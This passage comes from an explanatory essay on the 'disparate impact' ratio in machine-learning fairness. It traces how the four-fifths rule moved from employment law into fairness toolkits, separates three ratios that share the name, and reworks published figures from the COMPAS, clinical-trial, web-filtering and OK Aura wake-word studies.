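The ratio is awkward to use in training because developers train a model through many small adjustments, and a small adjustment changes the ratio only if it moves somebody across the line between "yes" and "no". Zafar and colleagues therefore used a substitute that changes smoothly, the covariance between a person's group and their distance from the line. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so keeping it near zero stops one group from being concentrated on the favorable side. In their experiments, a lower covariance went with a higher *p*, but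 they found no formula to convert one into the other.

On their second dataset, about a bank's marketing campaign, the classifiers reached similar rates of "yes" for both groups only by moving people in the favored group from "yes" to "no", because that reduced accuracy the least. A bank looking for customers would not want this result, but the ratio improves just as much as it would if more people in the other group got a "yes".

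Zafar and colleagues also wrote a version that limits the loss of accuracy and reduces the disparity as far as that limit allows. They present it as a counterpart to the "business necessity" defense. The match is loose, because an employer in court has to show that a practice is related to the job, and accurately predicting the employer's biased past decisions would not show that. The researchers consider the ratio suited to data in which past decisions may have been unfair. They warn that it can be "rather misleading" where the correct answers are known, because unequal rates may simply reflect those answers.

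### A standard output of software

Programmers soon put the ratio into *toolkits*, ready-made software for checking a model's fairness. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) reviewed seven toolkits and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. IBM's AI Fairness 360 called the measure the "disparate impact ratio". The Aequitas toolkit accepted any value between 0.8 and 1.25 and applied the same range to other measures, such as the ratio of two groups' false positive rates, although the agencies never proposed it for those. Another toolkit, Audit-AI, wrongly described the four-fifths rule as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC".

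Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception. It used the name "selection rate ratio" and included no suggested threshold. It accounted for more than half of the roughly 676,000 toolkit downloads that Watkins and colleagues counted. But they also found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, saw none, and took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit.

Amazon offers the measure in SageMaker Clarify, its cloud tool for checking data and models for bias. AWS's *Disparate Impact (DI)* defines it as the proportion of positive predictions for one group divided by the proportion for another. In the worked example, a model grants loans to 60% of middle-aged applicants and 50% of applicants of other ages. The page gives the result as ".5/.6 = 0.8" and calls it an adverse impact on the other ages. The quotient is 0.83, which is above four-fifths, so it would not normally count as evidence of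 adverse impact under the agencies' rule of thumb. The rule also doesn't cover this case, because it is for comparing people by race, sex and ethnic group in employment, not by age in lending.

Research papers use the threshold in much the same way. *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification* (2020) divides 0.25 by 0.583, gets 0.43, and concludes that the classifier is unfair because the ratio is below 0.8. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) explains that the Supreme Court made disparate impact by race illegal in hiring in 1971, and formally defines disparate impact as the ratio. This account omits the employer's right to justify the practice, which Feldman and colleagues had mentioned.

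### The COMPAS ratios

A recent legal study shows that such figures can be hard to interpret. COMPAS is a program that US courts use to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, took 60,789 records that the news organization ProPublica had collected and labeled each one as high or low risk according to its COMPAS score. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict the labels. The disparate impact ratio between Black people and everyone else was 0.4821 for the labels and 0.3755 for the model's predictions. They concluded that common AI models amplify the bias in their data.

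Cofone and Khern-am-nuai state that they put Black people's rate in the numerator and count "high risk" as the positive outcome. But that would give a ratio above 1, because Black people in the data have the high-risk label more often. According to a footnote, they are 2.07 times as likely to have it, and 1/2.07 is 0.48. The 0.48 therefore means that other people have the label about half as often as Black people.

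That makes the study's comparison with the 80% rule unsound, because the rule compares rates of favorable outcomes. For example, if 31% of Black people and 15% of others had the high-risk label, the ratio of the high-risk rates would be 0.48, but the ratio of the low-risk rates (69% and 85%) would be 0.81.

The fall from 0.48 to 0.38 shows that the model's predictions were more unequal than the labels it learned from. This can happen without any error in the program, because a yes-or-no prediction discards uncertainty. Suppose the only useful information a model has about people is their group, and 60% of one group and 30% of the other have the positive label. The most accurate predictions are "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second, so the ratio drops from 0.50 in the labels to 0 in the predictions.

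But the labels in this part of the study were COMPAS's own scores, not new arrests, so the model was trained to imitate COMPAS. The result does not show that COMPAS widened a gap that already existed in the arrest records, or that any particular prediction was wrong. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai infer from the better performance of such models that COMPAS probably amplifies bias at least as much as their model does. Better performance is weak evidence for this, because a less accurate model can have a smaller disparity.

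They also attribute 20.58% of the bias in the predictions to the model and the rest to the data. But 20.58% is how much the gap between the ratio and 1 grew, from 0.52 to 0.62, and the added part makes up only about 17% of the final gap. Their better evidence of racial bias comes from comparing people with similar recorded characteristics, without using the ratio. They estimated that Black people's risk scores were 12% to 19% higher in that comparison.

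### What the borrowing changed

Watkins and colleagues object that computer scientists now use "disparate impact" for three things: a body of law, a court's finding that someone has broken it, and a ratio. They compare the wording of the guidelines with the 2015 definition and find a series of changes:

| | Section 4(D) | The machine-learning definition |
|---|---|---|
| A ratio below 0.8 is | evidence for the enforcement agencies | disparate impact itself |
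| Outcome | selection for a job | any positive outcome |
| Groups | race, sex or ethnic group | any attribute with two values |
| Denominator | the group with the highest rate | the majority group |
| People covered | candidates for the job | whoever is in the dataset |

Changing the denominator can reverse the result. In the bank dataset that Zafar and colleagues used, about 95% of the clients are aged 25 to 60. About 10% of them signed up for the bank's product, compared with 34% of the younger and older clients. Dividing by the majority's rate gives a ratio of 3.3, which indicates no disparate impact. The guidelines divide by the highest rate instead, which gives a ratio of 0.30 and indicates disparate impact.

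Watkins and colleagues suggest an easy remedy for this part of the problem: dividing every group's rate by the highest one and reporting the lowest result, which for two groups is the same as the p% rule. They would still drop the name "disparate impact", because no formula covers the choice of comparison population or the employer's defense. They also worry that developers who alter the data enough to pass will think they have removed discrimination.

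The criticism applies more to the toolkits than to Feldman and colleagues, who acknowledged that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" and that an employer can justify a disparity. But they still call results with a ratio of at least 0.8 "legal", which is the confusion Watkins and colleagues criticize. The critics overstate their case when they call the ratio irrelevant to a legal finding, because courts have sometimes accepted a ratio below four-fifths as enough for a prima facie case.

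### Testing a past practice and building a future model

Raghavan and Kim (2024) argue that using the ratio as a target in model development creates problems of its own, even if the developer accepts that the ratio isn't the law. Courts apply the test retrospectively, after an employer has made its decisions about real applicants, and the judge asks whether a particular practice caused the disparity. A developer uses the ratio prospectively, searching for the most accurate model whose ratio is at least four-fifths, so the ratio helps determine which model the company gets.

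Companies that sell hiring software often build a model, test it for differences in selection rates, remove the data that contribute to any large difference, and rebuild it until it passes. This may be a sincere attempt to avoid discrimination, but a model that picks people at random would also pass, so passing doesn't show that the model predicts anything relevant to the job. Passing also makes it hard for a rejected applicant to establish a prima facie case, and without one, the company never has to show that the model's predictions are relevant to the job.

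A prospective test depends on the developer's guess about who will apply. A model can pass on data from New York and fail in Atlanta, or fail in New York a few years later. The developer also chooses the test data, so a company whose model selects too few women could add well-qualified women to the data until the ratio looks acceptable, without changing the model. Sometimes it isn't clear who the candidates are. If a program searches a website's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter, the pool might be everyone on the site, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications.

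Developers have one advantage over a court. An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so a later investigator can't tell which rejections were mistakes. But the data used to build a model usually include actual outcomes, such as how long past employees stayed. Raghavan and Kim explain that a developer can use these outcomes to check whether the model is equally accurate for each group and whether the same score means the same thing for each. They want pre-deployment audits to include these checks as well as selection rates.

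### The ratio as a screen

Raghavan and Kim nevertheless defend comparisons of selection rates as a reasonable place to start. Checks against recorded outcomes are only as reliable as the records. If supervisors have always given women unfairly low ratings, a model that predicts those ratings accurately will look fair even though it repeats the supervisors' bias. A comparison of selection rates doesn't use the ratings, so it can still reveal the disparity. It also gives a company a reason to look for another model, since several models may be about equally accurate but differ widely in how they treat each group.

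Software makes this kind of screening easier. Kim and Eisler (2026) point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that an algorithm has specified rules and reproducible outputs, so an investigator can measure its disparities under controlled conditions. When a human manager makes the decisions, it is nearly impossible to separate the cause of a disparity from "holistic judgment".

This argument is close to the agencies' original case for the rule, which was that it offered an easy way to decide where to investigate. It is a good argument for investigating a model with a low ratio, but it does not support the "pass" that some toolkits give to a model with a high one.

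The ratio is less useful when the labels can be trusted. Anyone can check whether an OK Aura clip contains the phrase by listening to it, so a ratio of detection rates adds little to a direct count of the detector's mistakes.

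## Three ratios that share one name

Researchers have used the name "disparate impact" for three different ratios between groups in a dataset. Here, *d* is the group that may be at a disadvantage and *a* is the comparison group. The dataset holds n_d records from group *d* and n_a from group *a*. N_d and N_a are the sizes of the same groups in the *reference population*, which is the population the auditor compares the dataset with.

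- The *label-rate ratio* is P(Y = 1 | d) / P(Y = 1 | a). It compares how often each group's records carry the positive label, as in the 2015 definition by Feldman and colleagues.
- The *headcount ratio* is n_d / n_a. It compares how many records each group has. The 0.72 for the OK Aura clips is a headcount ratio, although López and colleagues print the label-rate formula above it.
- The *inclusion ratio* is (n_d / N_d) / (n_a / N_a). It compares the share of each group's members who are in the dataset.

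Rearranging the inclusion ratio shows how it relates to the headcount ratio:

(n_d / N_d) / (n_a / N_a) = (n_d / n_a) / (N_d / N_a).

The inclusion ratio is therefore the headcount ratio divided by the ratio of the two groups' sizes in the population. The headcount and inclusion ratios are equal only if the two groups are the same size in the population. The inclusion ratio is also the selection-rate ratio from employment law, with the population as the applicant pool and a place in the dataset as the job.

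### One dataset, three results

Suppose a dataset has 850 records from group A and 150 from group B, and half of each group's records have the positive label. The population is 90% A and 10% B.

| Ratio, B to A | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount ratio | 150/850 | 0.18 |
| Inclusion ratio | (150/850) / (10/90) | 1.59 |
| Label-rate ratio | 0.50/0.50 | 1.00 |

An auditor who applied the 0.8 threshold to the headcount ratio would report a severe shortage of B, but the inclusion ratio shows that B is over-represented. If the population is a million people, the dataset includes 150 of the 100,000 in B and 850 of the 900,000 in A, so a member of B is 59% more likely to be included. The label-rate ratio shows no difference between the groups.

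All three results are correct, and each can change while the other two stay the same or nearly the same. If only 30 of B's records had the positive label, the label-rate ratio would be 0.40 and nothing else in the table would change. If the developer used the same dataset in a city where 30% of the people belong to B, the inclusion ratio would fall to 0.41.

The 0.8 threshold makes the confusion worse, because researchers have applied it to more than one of these ratios. *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias* (Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi, 2019) defines a "representation rate", which is a headcount ratio, and a "statistical rate", which is a label-rate ratio. It gives the 80% rule from US labor law as a common way to relax either one. This is a very demanding standard for headcounts. With two groups, a ratio of at least 0.8 requires the smaller group to supply at least 44% of the records. A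 dataset that matched the population in the example, with 900 records from A and 100 from B, would have a headcount ratio of 0.11. To reach 0.8, B's share of the records would have to be more than four times its share of the population.

Improving one ratio can also make another worse. *Affinity Clustering Framework for Data Debiasing Using Pairwise Distribution Discrepancy* (Ghodsi and Ntoutsi, 2023) uses US census records in which the positive label means an income above $50,000. In the Colorado records, 88% of people were White and 2.6% were Black, a headcount ratio of 0.03. Adding records of minority residents from states with similar data raised the headcount ratio to 0.53. But the label-rate ratio between Black and White people, which Ghodsi and Ntoutsi call disparate impact, fell from 0.61 to 0.49. Their method balances group sizes without using the labels, so it can move the label-rate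 ratio in either direction. In Montana, the label-rate ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.86.

### Enrollment in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long been interested in who takes part in drug trials, since doctors apply the results to patients who did not. Qi, Cahan and colleagues (2021) adapted the disparate impact ratio to measure participation in *Quantifying representativeness in randomized clinical trials using machine learning fairness metrics*. They treat recruitment as a classifier that sorts everyone with a disease into "enrolled" and "not enrolled". Disparate impact is then an inclusion ratio, calculated as one group's enrollment rate divided by the rate for everyone else.

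Enrollment rates are tiny, and calculating them requires an estimate of the number of patients in each group. Qi and colleagues show that the ratio can be calculated without these estimates. It equals the group's odds in the trial divided by its odds in the population, where the odds are the group's share divided by the remaining share. The sizes of the trial and the population cancel out, so the calculation needs only the group's percentage of each.

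ACCORD, a large trial of treatments for type 2 diabetes, is one of their examples. Women were 38.6% of its participants. In a national health survey, they were 44.5% of the people who reported having diabetes. The calculation is

(0.386/0.614) / (0.445/0.555) = 0.629/0.802 = 0.78.

A woman with diabetes was therefore 78% as likely as a man with diabetes to be in the trial. A simpler method divides the two percentages for women, 38.6 by 44.5, to get 0.87. That figure is closer to 1 because it compares women with all patients, including women. The two methods give nearly the same result for a small group, but here they fall on opposite sides of 0.8. A report that gives a "representation ratio" has to state which method it used.

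Qi and colleagues prefer the logarithm of the ratio. On that scale, 0 means equal enrollment rates, and a group with half the enrollment rate of everyone else is as far from 0 as a group with twice the rate. They call a group underrepresented if its ratio is below 0.8 and highly underrepresented if it is below 0.6, and they use the reciprocals of these limits for overrepresentation. Before applying the limits, they test whether chance could explain the difference. They took the limits from earlier writing on fairness, so a ratio of 0.78 is not evidence that the trial's results are wrong for women.

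Their results for two trials of blood pressure treatment differ widely when converted back to plain ratios. The ratio for women was 0.81 in ALLHAT, just inside the acceptable range, but 0.51 in SPRINT, which means a woman with high blood pressure was about half as likely as a man to take part. Non-Hispanic Black patients were overrepresented in both trials and in ACCORD, with ratios between 1.4 and 2.8, which may reflect recruitment efforts or the location of the clinics. In ACCORD, the ratio for Black women was 1.22, within the acceptable range, although the ratio for women as a whole was below it. Women who were not Black accounted for most of that shortfall, which a comparison by sex alone would not have shown.

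The method does not seem to have become routine. *Beyond demographic tables*, a later paper on the same problem, describes the usual practice as comparing tables of age, sex and ethnicity by hand, with no standard measure.

### Choosing the reference population

The inclusion ratio depends as much on the chosen population as on the dataset, just as the comparison in Hazelwood did. A few hard cases show what choosing a population for a dataset involves.

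When a disease is more common in one group, the inclusion ratio depends on whether the dataset is compared with the general population or with patients. Suppose three quarters of the people with a certain disease are women, and 60% of the scans in a dataset come from women. The inclusion ratio for women is 1.5 compared with the general population, which is half women, but 0.5 compared with patients. The second figure is more useful if doctors will use the model only on people who have the disease, and Qi and colleagues chose patients for this reason. The same reason doesn't apply to a screening tool, which doctors will use mostly on people who turn out to be healthy.

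Patient counts can be incomplete or out of date. The national survey identified people with diabetes by asking them, so it missed anyone without a diagnosis. If members of one group see doctors less often, more of their cases go unrecorded. The group then looks too small in the reference population, which inflates its inclusion ratio. The patient population can also change over time. *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, a study of a public collection of medical images built up during the pandemic, found that the demographic difference between COVID-19 patients and the census population kept shifting. Qi and colleagues compared all three trials with a survey from 2015 and 2016, although ALLHAT had enrolled its patients in the 1990s.

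Eligibility rules also complicate the ratio. Neither blood pressure trial enrolled anyone under 40, so the ratio for that group is 0. Qi and colleagues accept that a trial may have good reasons to exclude people. Limiting the reference population to eligible people would remove the zero, but it would also hide the exclusion, and doctors would still have no evidence from these trials for younger patients. Auditors should report both figures, because the ratio based on eligible people describes recruitment, while the ratio based on the full population describes how widely the results apply.

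If 80% of a voice assistant's users are men, a dataset with 800 recordings of men and 200 of women has an inclusion ratio of 1 relative to the users, and 0.25 relative to a population that is half women. Matching the users makes sense if women have little interest in the product, but much less sense if they stopped using it because it kept misunderstanding them. In that case the developer would be using the product's past failure to justify collecting few recordings of women for the next version. The four-fifths rule has the same weakness when an employer's reputation discourages women from applying.

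The current users are therefore a poor reference population for a product that the developer hopes to sell more widely. The intended users are a better one, though a developer can define this group to suit the data it already has. An auditor can guard against this by asking the developer to define the group in writing before anyone computes the ratio.

Sometimes the reference population is another dataset. In *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, artificial patient records count as fair if they reproduce the subgroups of the real records equally well. This is a sensible test of the copying, but if the real records include half as many women as they should, an artificial set that passes the test will also include half as many as it should.

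Ghodsi and Ntoutsi had 5,547 usable census records from Montana, only about 20 of them for Black residents. If the sample accurately reflects the state's population, the inclusion ratio is close to 1, but 20 people are far too few for a model to learn much about the group.

Ghodsi and Ntoutsi compared two common ways of evening out such data. One discards records at random until every group is as small as the smallest, which in Montana leaves about 60 people in total. The headcount ratio becomes 1 because the developer has discarded nearly all the records of the other groups. The other method generates artificial records by blending existing ones until the groups are equal. That also gives a headcount ratio of 1, but some 5,000 records of Black residents then derive from the same 20 people. In all five states they examined, models trained on real records borrowed from similar states were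 more accurate than models trained on data evened out by either method.

None of the three ratios depends on the size of the dataset. A dataset a hundred times larger, with 2,000 Black residents among half a million people, would have the same ratios but be far more useful. For small groups, the number of different people matters more than any ratio, and a developer may have good reason to include many more of them than their share of the population would imply.

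### Filters that keep or drop records

Most datasets have no list of rejected candidates, but datasets built from the web often do. Developers of large models gather text and images by the billion, then run automatic filters that discard most of them. The filters keep or drop each record, so each group has a *retention rate*, and dividing one group's rate by another's gives a true selection-rate ratio. The auditor doesn't have to choose a reference population, because the unfiltered collection is the applicant pool.

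*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, reports that text-quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar sources favor writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured retention rates for CommonPool, a public collection of images with captions from the web. They studied a version with 12.8 million pairs. The filter uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well a caption matches its image, and keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. The collection has no information about the people in it, so Hong and colleagues used software to guess the sex of people in images that showed a single face:

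| | Female | Male | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2,444 | 3,070 | 0.80 |
| Images kept | 608 | 847 | 0.72 |
| Retention rate | 24.9% | 27.6% | 0.90 |

As in hiring, multiplying the first ratio by the ratio of the rates gives the final ratio (0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72). Most of the imbalance was already in the collected data, and the filter added the rest.

A second program for guessing sex gave a similar result. It counted 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, which implies a retention ratio of about 0.87. Hong and colleagues call this *exclusion amplification*, meaning that the filter removes a larger share of a group that already has fewer records.

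Both retention ratios would pass the four-fifths rule, which shows that the threshold is of little use here. Developers often apply several filters in a row, and the ratios multiply. Three filters with a ratio of 0.9 each would give a combined ratio of 0.73, below the threshold of 0.8. An auditor who tested each filter separately would pass all three, so the final dataset needs a check as well.

The effect was much larger for language. The filter kept 48% of English captions, which made up 35.5% of a sample. Since it keeps 30% of all pairs, the retention rate for other languages must have been about 20%, a ratio of 0.42. This is unsurprising because CLIP learned from English captions, but it raised English from about a third of the collection to more than half.

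Exclusion amplification does not always occur, however. White people appeared in about two thirds of the single-face images, but the filter kept a smaller share of images of White people than of Latino or Black people, which reduced the majority's lead over those two groups. Only images of Asian people had a lower retention rate.

These figures also depend on how the researchers identified the groups. When Hong and colleagues searched the captions for words instead of analyzing faces, pairs mentioning women had a retention rate of 61%, more than twice the rate for images of female faces. This is probably partly because the search used English words. A retention rate for women is hard to interpret unless the auditor explains how the count was made. A low rate also does not show that CLIP responds to a person's sex or race, since some groups may appear more often on websites with careless captions.

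A retention rate also needs the right denominator. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters that developers use to remove offensive text from training data. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four, a list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (those who are not transgender). The 76.8% is therefore not the share of all sentences about transgender people that the list would remove.

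The difference could reverse the result. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each group, and at least one filter flags 100 sentences about transgender people and 200 about cisgender people. At the published rates, the list would remove 77 sentences about transgender people and 97 about cisgender people, so it would retain slightly more of the sentences about transgender people. These counts are invented, and earlier research on word lists suggests the opposite is more likely. But we can't tell from the published rates which group loses more of its text without a count of all the sentences about each group, including those that no filter flagged.

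### Indexes for many groups at once

The three ratios compare two groups at a time. Eight groups make 28 pairs, so some researchers prefer an index that summarizes all the groups in one number. *A data quality approach to the identification of discrimination risk* (Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati, 2021) compares four such indexes. All four range from 0, when every record comes from one group, to 1, when all groups are equally large. In the formulas, *m* is the number of groups, *f* is a group's share of the records, and Σ is a sum over all the groups.

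- The *Gini index* is (1 − Σf²) × m/(m − 1). The part in parentheses is the chance that two records drawn at random come from different groups.
- The *Shannon index* is −Σ(f ln f) / ln m. It measures how uncertain the group of a randomly drawn record is.
- The *Simpson index* is (1/Σf² − 1) / (m − 1). Here 1/Σf² can be read as an effective number of groups, which is lower when a few groups dominate.
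- The *imbalance ratio* is the smallest share divided by the largest.

With two groups, the imbalance ratio is simply the headcount ratio, with the smaller group on top. The other indexes give quite different values for the same data. The table compares the dataset of 850 and 150 records with one that matches the population exactly:

| Records from A and B | Gini | Shannon | Simpson | Imbalance ratio | Inclusion ratio |
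|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 and 150 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 1.59 |
| 900 and 100 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The proportional dataset scores worse on all four indexes because none of them uses a reference population. They measure how similar the groups are in size, which is useful if the aim is equal numbers.

These measures also treat unevenness differently. Suppose a dataset has seven equal groups and no records from an eighth. The Gini index is 0.98, the Shannon index 0.94 and the Simpson index 0.86, which all suggest almost perfect balance. The imbalance ratio is 0. It would also be 0 if six of the eight groups were missing, because it depends only on the sizes of the smallest and largest groups.

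Vetrò and colleagues tested the indexes on 23 made-up distributions, which they had first judged to be balanced, imbalanced or uncertain. The imbalance ratio best matched their judgments about which ones were imbalanced, with an accuracy of 88%, against 58% for Gini and Shannon. Those judgments are a shaky standard, though, because they counted seven equal groups and an empty eighth as balanced, while writing elsewhere that a dataset with no records from some group is imbalanced. They advise against relying on the imbalance ratio when a few groups are empty or nearly so, and suggest using it together with the Simpson index. But an audit of representation should detect empty groups, so the ratio's sensitivity to them is more of an advantage than they allow.

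They also checked whether low balance goes with unfair predictions, using 30 characteristics, such as sex and country of origin, from well-known datasets on crime, credit, income and schooling. The imbalance ratio again did best. Its rank correlation with the gap between groups in true positive rates (the share of actual positives that a model identifies) was −0.67, compared with −0.47 for the Gini index. For false positive rates, the correlations were −0.29 and 0.01, respectively.

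These correlations probably overstate how much an uneven dataset contributes to unfair predictions. The characteristics had between 2 and 42 groups, and those with many groups usually included some tiny ones. A tiny group lowers the imbalance ratio and has erratic error rates, which widen the measured gaps even if the model treats everyone alike. In the juvenile justice data, country of origin had 35 groups, an imbalance ratio of 0, and some of the largest gaps.

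The two medical papers on representativeness, on trials and on imaging, use an index that takes the population into account. This index, the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, compares the groups' shares of the dataset with their shares of the population. It is 0 when the shares are identical and, in its usual form, 1 when the dataset and the population have no group in common. The distance doesn't show which groups have too few records. It is about 0.06 for the dataset with 850 records from A and 150 from B, and only slightly higher, about 0.08, for a dataset with 950 from A and 50 from B, but B's inclusion ratio is 1.59 in the first dataset and 0.47 in the second.

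## The ratio applied to a speech dataset: OK Aura

López and colleagues published disparate impact ratios for the OK Aura training and validation data, along with the detector's test scores for the same groups. The ratios are 0.717 for sex, 0.680 for age and 0.169 for accent. The scores differ most by age, although accent has the lowest ratio, and the age group with fewer clips got the better score. But all the differences are tiny, and the published figures imply that each is due to a few missed clips.

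### The recordings and the detector

Telefónica, a Spanish telecommunications company, recorded the clips for its home voice assistant, Aura. *TASE* (Cámbara, López and colleagues, 2022) describes two rounds of recording. The first produced about 4,300 clips from 360 speakers, including most of the clips that contain the phrase "OK Aura". The second added 1,247 clips from 80 speakers and concentrated on situations where Telefónica's detectors tended to do badly. The collection has since grown to about 5,800 clips from 546 speakers. Outsiders can request access to the *Okey Aura Wake-up Word Dataset* (2024), a subset the size of the second round, but this is not enough to recount the groups in the whole collection.

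The detector cuts 1.5 seconds of audio into 29 overlapping slices and summarizes the strength of the different frequencies in each slice with 13 numbers. A *gated recurrent unit*, a kind of neural network, reads the slices in order and updates a running memory of 200 numbers after each one. A final layer turns that memory into a score. The whole model has about 145,600 adjustable numbers and takes about 25 milliseconds to produce a score on a Pixel XL phone.

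In the 2022 version of the data, all 4,651 examples of the phrase "OK Aura" came from Telefónica's own clips. Most of the 50,737 examples without the phrase came from Common Voice, a public collection that the ratios leave out. If the newer mix is similar, the ratios cover nearly all the speech used to train the detector on the phrase, but only a small part of the training speech without it.

### What the three ratios count

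The study gives the formula for a label-rate ratio, but the numbers it reports are probably headcount ratios. For sex, dividing the clip counts gives 0.7165, and the study's table lists 0.7170, which looks like 0.717 with a zero added. The text also describes the results as over-representation of men and of central southern speakers, which fits a headcount ratio. López and colleagues show the clip counts for age and accent only as charts, so readers can't recalculate those ratios exactly.

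The accent figure of 0.169 would be hard to explain as a ratio of label rates. A rate cannot exceed 100%, so at most 17% of the northern clips could have contained the phrase. About 84% of all clips contained the phrase in the two rounds of recording that Cámbara and colleagues describe.

The test data support the same conclusion. The study's table of scores lists only 500 of the 575 test clips by sex. Those 500 are probably the clips that contain the phrase, because every detection rate that Cámbara and colleagues printed for their test set is a multiple of 0.002, or one clip in 500. If so, 70 of the 90 northern test clips and 278 of the 313 central southern ones contain the phrase, which gives a label-rate ratio of about 0.88. That is far from 0.169, so 0.169 most likely means that the training and validation data have about 17 clips of northern speakers for every 100 of central southern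 speakers.

López and colleagues intended to report the most unequal pair of groups for each attribute, but they first dropped every group with fewer than 20 test clips. That removed speakers aged 20 or under, who do not appear in the test set, and those over 50, who have seven clips from one person. Both groups are also scarce in the training data, so including them would have lowered the age ratio below 0.680. The same cutoff left only four of the fifteen accent labels.

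### Comparing the ratios with the scores

The study measures performance with the *F1 score*, which combines two rates. *Precision* is the share of the detector's activations that are correct, and *recall* is the share of spoken phrases that it detects. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that is poor on either rate scores low. These are the results for the *baseline*, the detector before any attempt to make it fairer:

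| Attribute | Group with fewer clips | Group with more clips | Ratio | Largest F1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women: 0.9825 | Men: 0.9863 | 0.717 | 0.0038 |
| Age | 21–30: 0.9956 | 41–50: 0.9827 | 0.680 | 0.0129 |
| Accent | Northern: 0.9781 | Central southern: 0.9873 | 0.169 | 0.0092 |

Women and northern speakers have fewer clips and lower scores, as one would expect if a shortage of data harmed accuracy. Age shows the opposite pattern. The 21–30 group has about two thirds as many clips as the 41–50 group but the best score of any group in the study. A developer who used the ratio to decide whose voices to record next would have recruited more people in their twenties.

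The size of the ratio is also a poor guide to the size of the gap. Sex and age have nearly the same ratio, but the gap for age is more than three times as large. Accent has by far the lowest ratio but only the second-largest gap.

López and colleagues write that imbalance in the data "co-occurs" with differences in performance. This is true, but it would be true of almost any dataset, because groups rarely have exactly equal numbers of clips or scores that match to four decimal places.

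### How many clips make a gap

An F1 score can also be written in terms of clips:

F1 = 2 × detected / (2 × detected + missed + false alarms).

Since clips come in whole numbers, it is possible to work back from the published scores to the errors behind them. The 21–30 group has 115 test clips with the phrase. If the detector caught 114 of them and raised no false alarms, its score would be 228/229, or 0.9956, which is the published figure. The other eight baseline scores also fit a whole number of misses and no false alarms:

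| Group | Clips with the phrase | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 296 | 8 | 2.7% |
| Women | 204 | 7 | 3.4% |
| 21–30 | 115 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 31–40 | 118 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 41–50 | 265 | 9 | 3.4% |
| Central southern | 278 | 7 | 2.5% |
| Southern | 84 | 3 | 3.6% |
| Northern | 70 | 3 | 4.3% |
| Non-native | 39 | 1 | 2.6% |

If the detector had caught two more of the women's clips, women would have had the better score. If it had missed people in their twenties as often as people in their forties, it would have missed four of their clips instead of one, so the widest gap in the study amounts to about three clips.

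The test provides little evidence about false alarms, the other kind of error, because only 75 of the clips lack the phrase, 50 from women and 25 from men. Yet a user might be much less happy with a device that starts listening when nobody said the phrase than with one that occasionally needs "OK Aura" repeated.

One speaker could account for any of these differences. The clips for the 21–30 group come from 11 people and the northern clips from seven, and someone who mumbles the phrase once may well mumble it every time. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) recommends scoring each speaker first and then averaging over speakers, so that the certainty of the result depends on the number of people, not clips. In the paper's example, detecting a gap of ten percentage points in the error rate takes about 35 speakers per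 group. The largest group in the OK Aura test set, men, has 27 speakers, and the gaps in the share of missed clips are under three percentage points.

López and colleagues compare groups using a method from *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which gives a formula for the number of samples an auditor needs. Halving the gap between groups quadruples that number. The test set has 500 clips with the phrase. The formula gives about 17,500 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the miss rates of 3.4% for women and 2.7% for men, even if every clip came from a different person.

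An earlier experiment indicates how uncertain the scores are. In *Robust Wake-up Word Detection by Two-stage Multi-resolution Ensembles*, López, Luque and colleagues (2023) tested the same detector design on the same test clips with background noise added. In one of the quieter conditions, its F1 score was 0.988, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.977 to 0.996. All nine group scores from the fairness study lie inside that interval, but the interval is for the whole test set, and one for a single group would be wider.

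In the noisiest condition, the score fell to 0.710, a far bigger effect than any difference between groups in the fairness study. The detector missed only 3% of the phrases in that study, which left little room for a gap between groups. The same detector might treat groups less equally in a noisy room.

### Frequency masking

López and colleagues then tried several ways to narrow the gaps without giving the model each speaker's group. They preferred *frequency masking*, which blanks out a random band of frequencies in about a fifth of the training clips. Women's and men's voices differ in pitch, for example, and masking trains the detector to recognize the phrase from several bands instead of relying on one.

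Masking alters the sound of some clips during training but not the number of clips in each group, so the three ratios stayed the same. The men's score fell from 0.9863 to 0.9828, and the women's rose from 0.9825 to 0.9851. The gap shrank from 0.0038 to 0.0023, and women now had the better score, even though there were still 72 clips of women for every 100 of men.

The same ratio accompanied first a gap in men's favor and then one in women's favor. The reversal itself does not deserve much weight, since it amounts to two more misses for men and one fewer for women in the published scores. López and colleagues report a single result for each method, and training the same detector again from a different random start might change the scores by as much.

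The gaps narrowed even though the detector missed 16 phrases in total instead of 15. The scores of northern, southern and non-native speakers did not change. The difference between northern and central southern speakers shrank only because the detector missed two more central southern clips.

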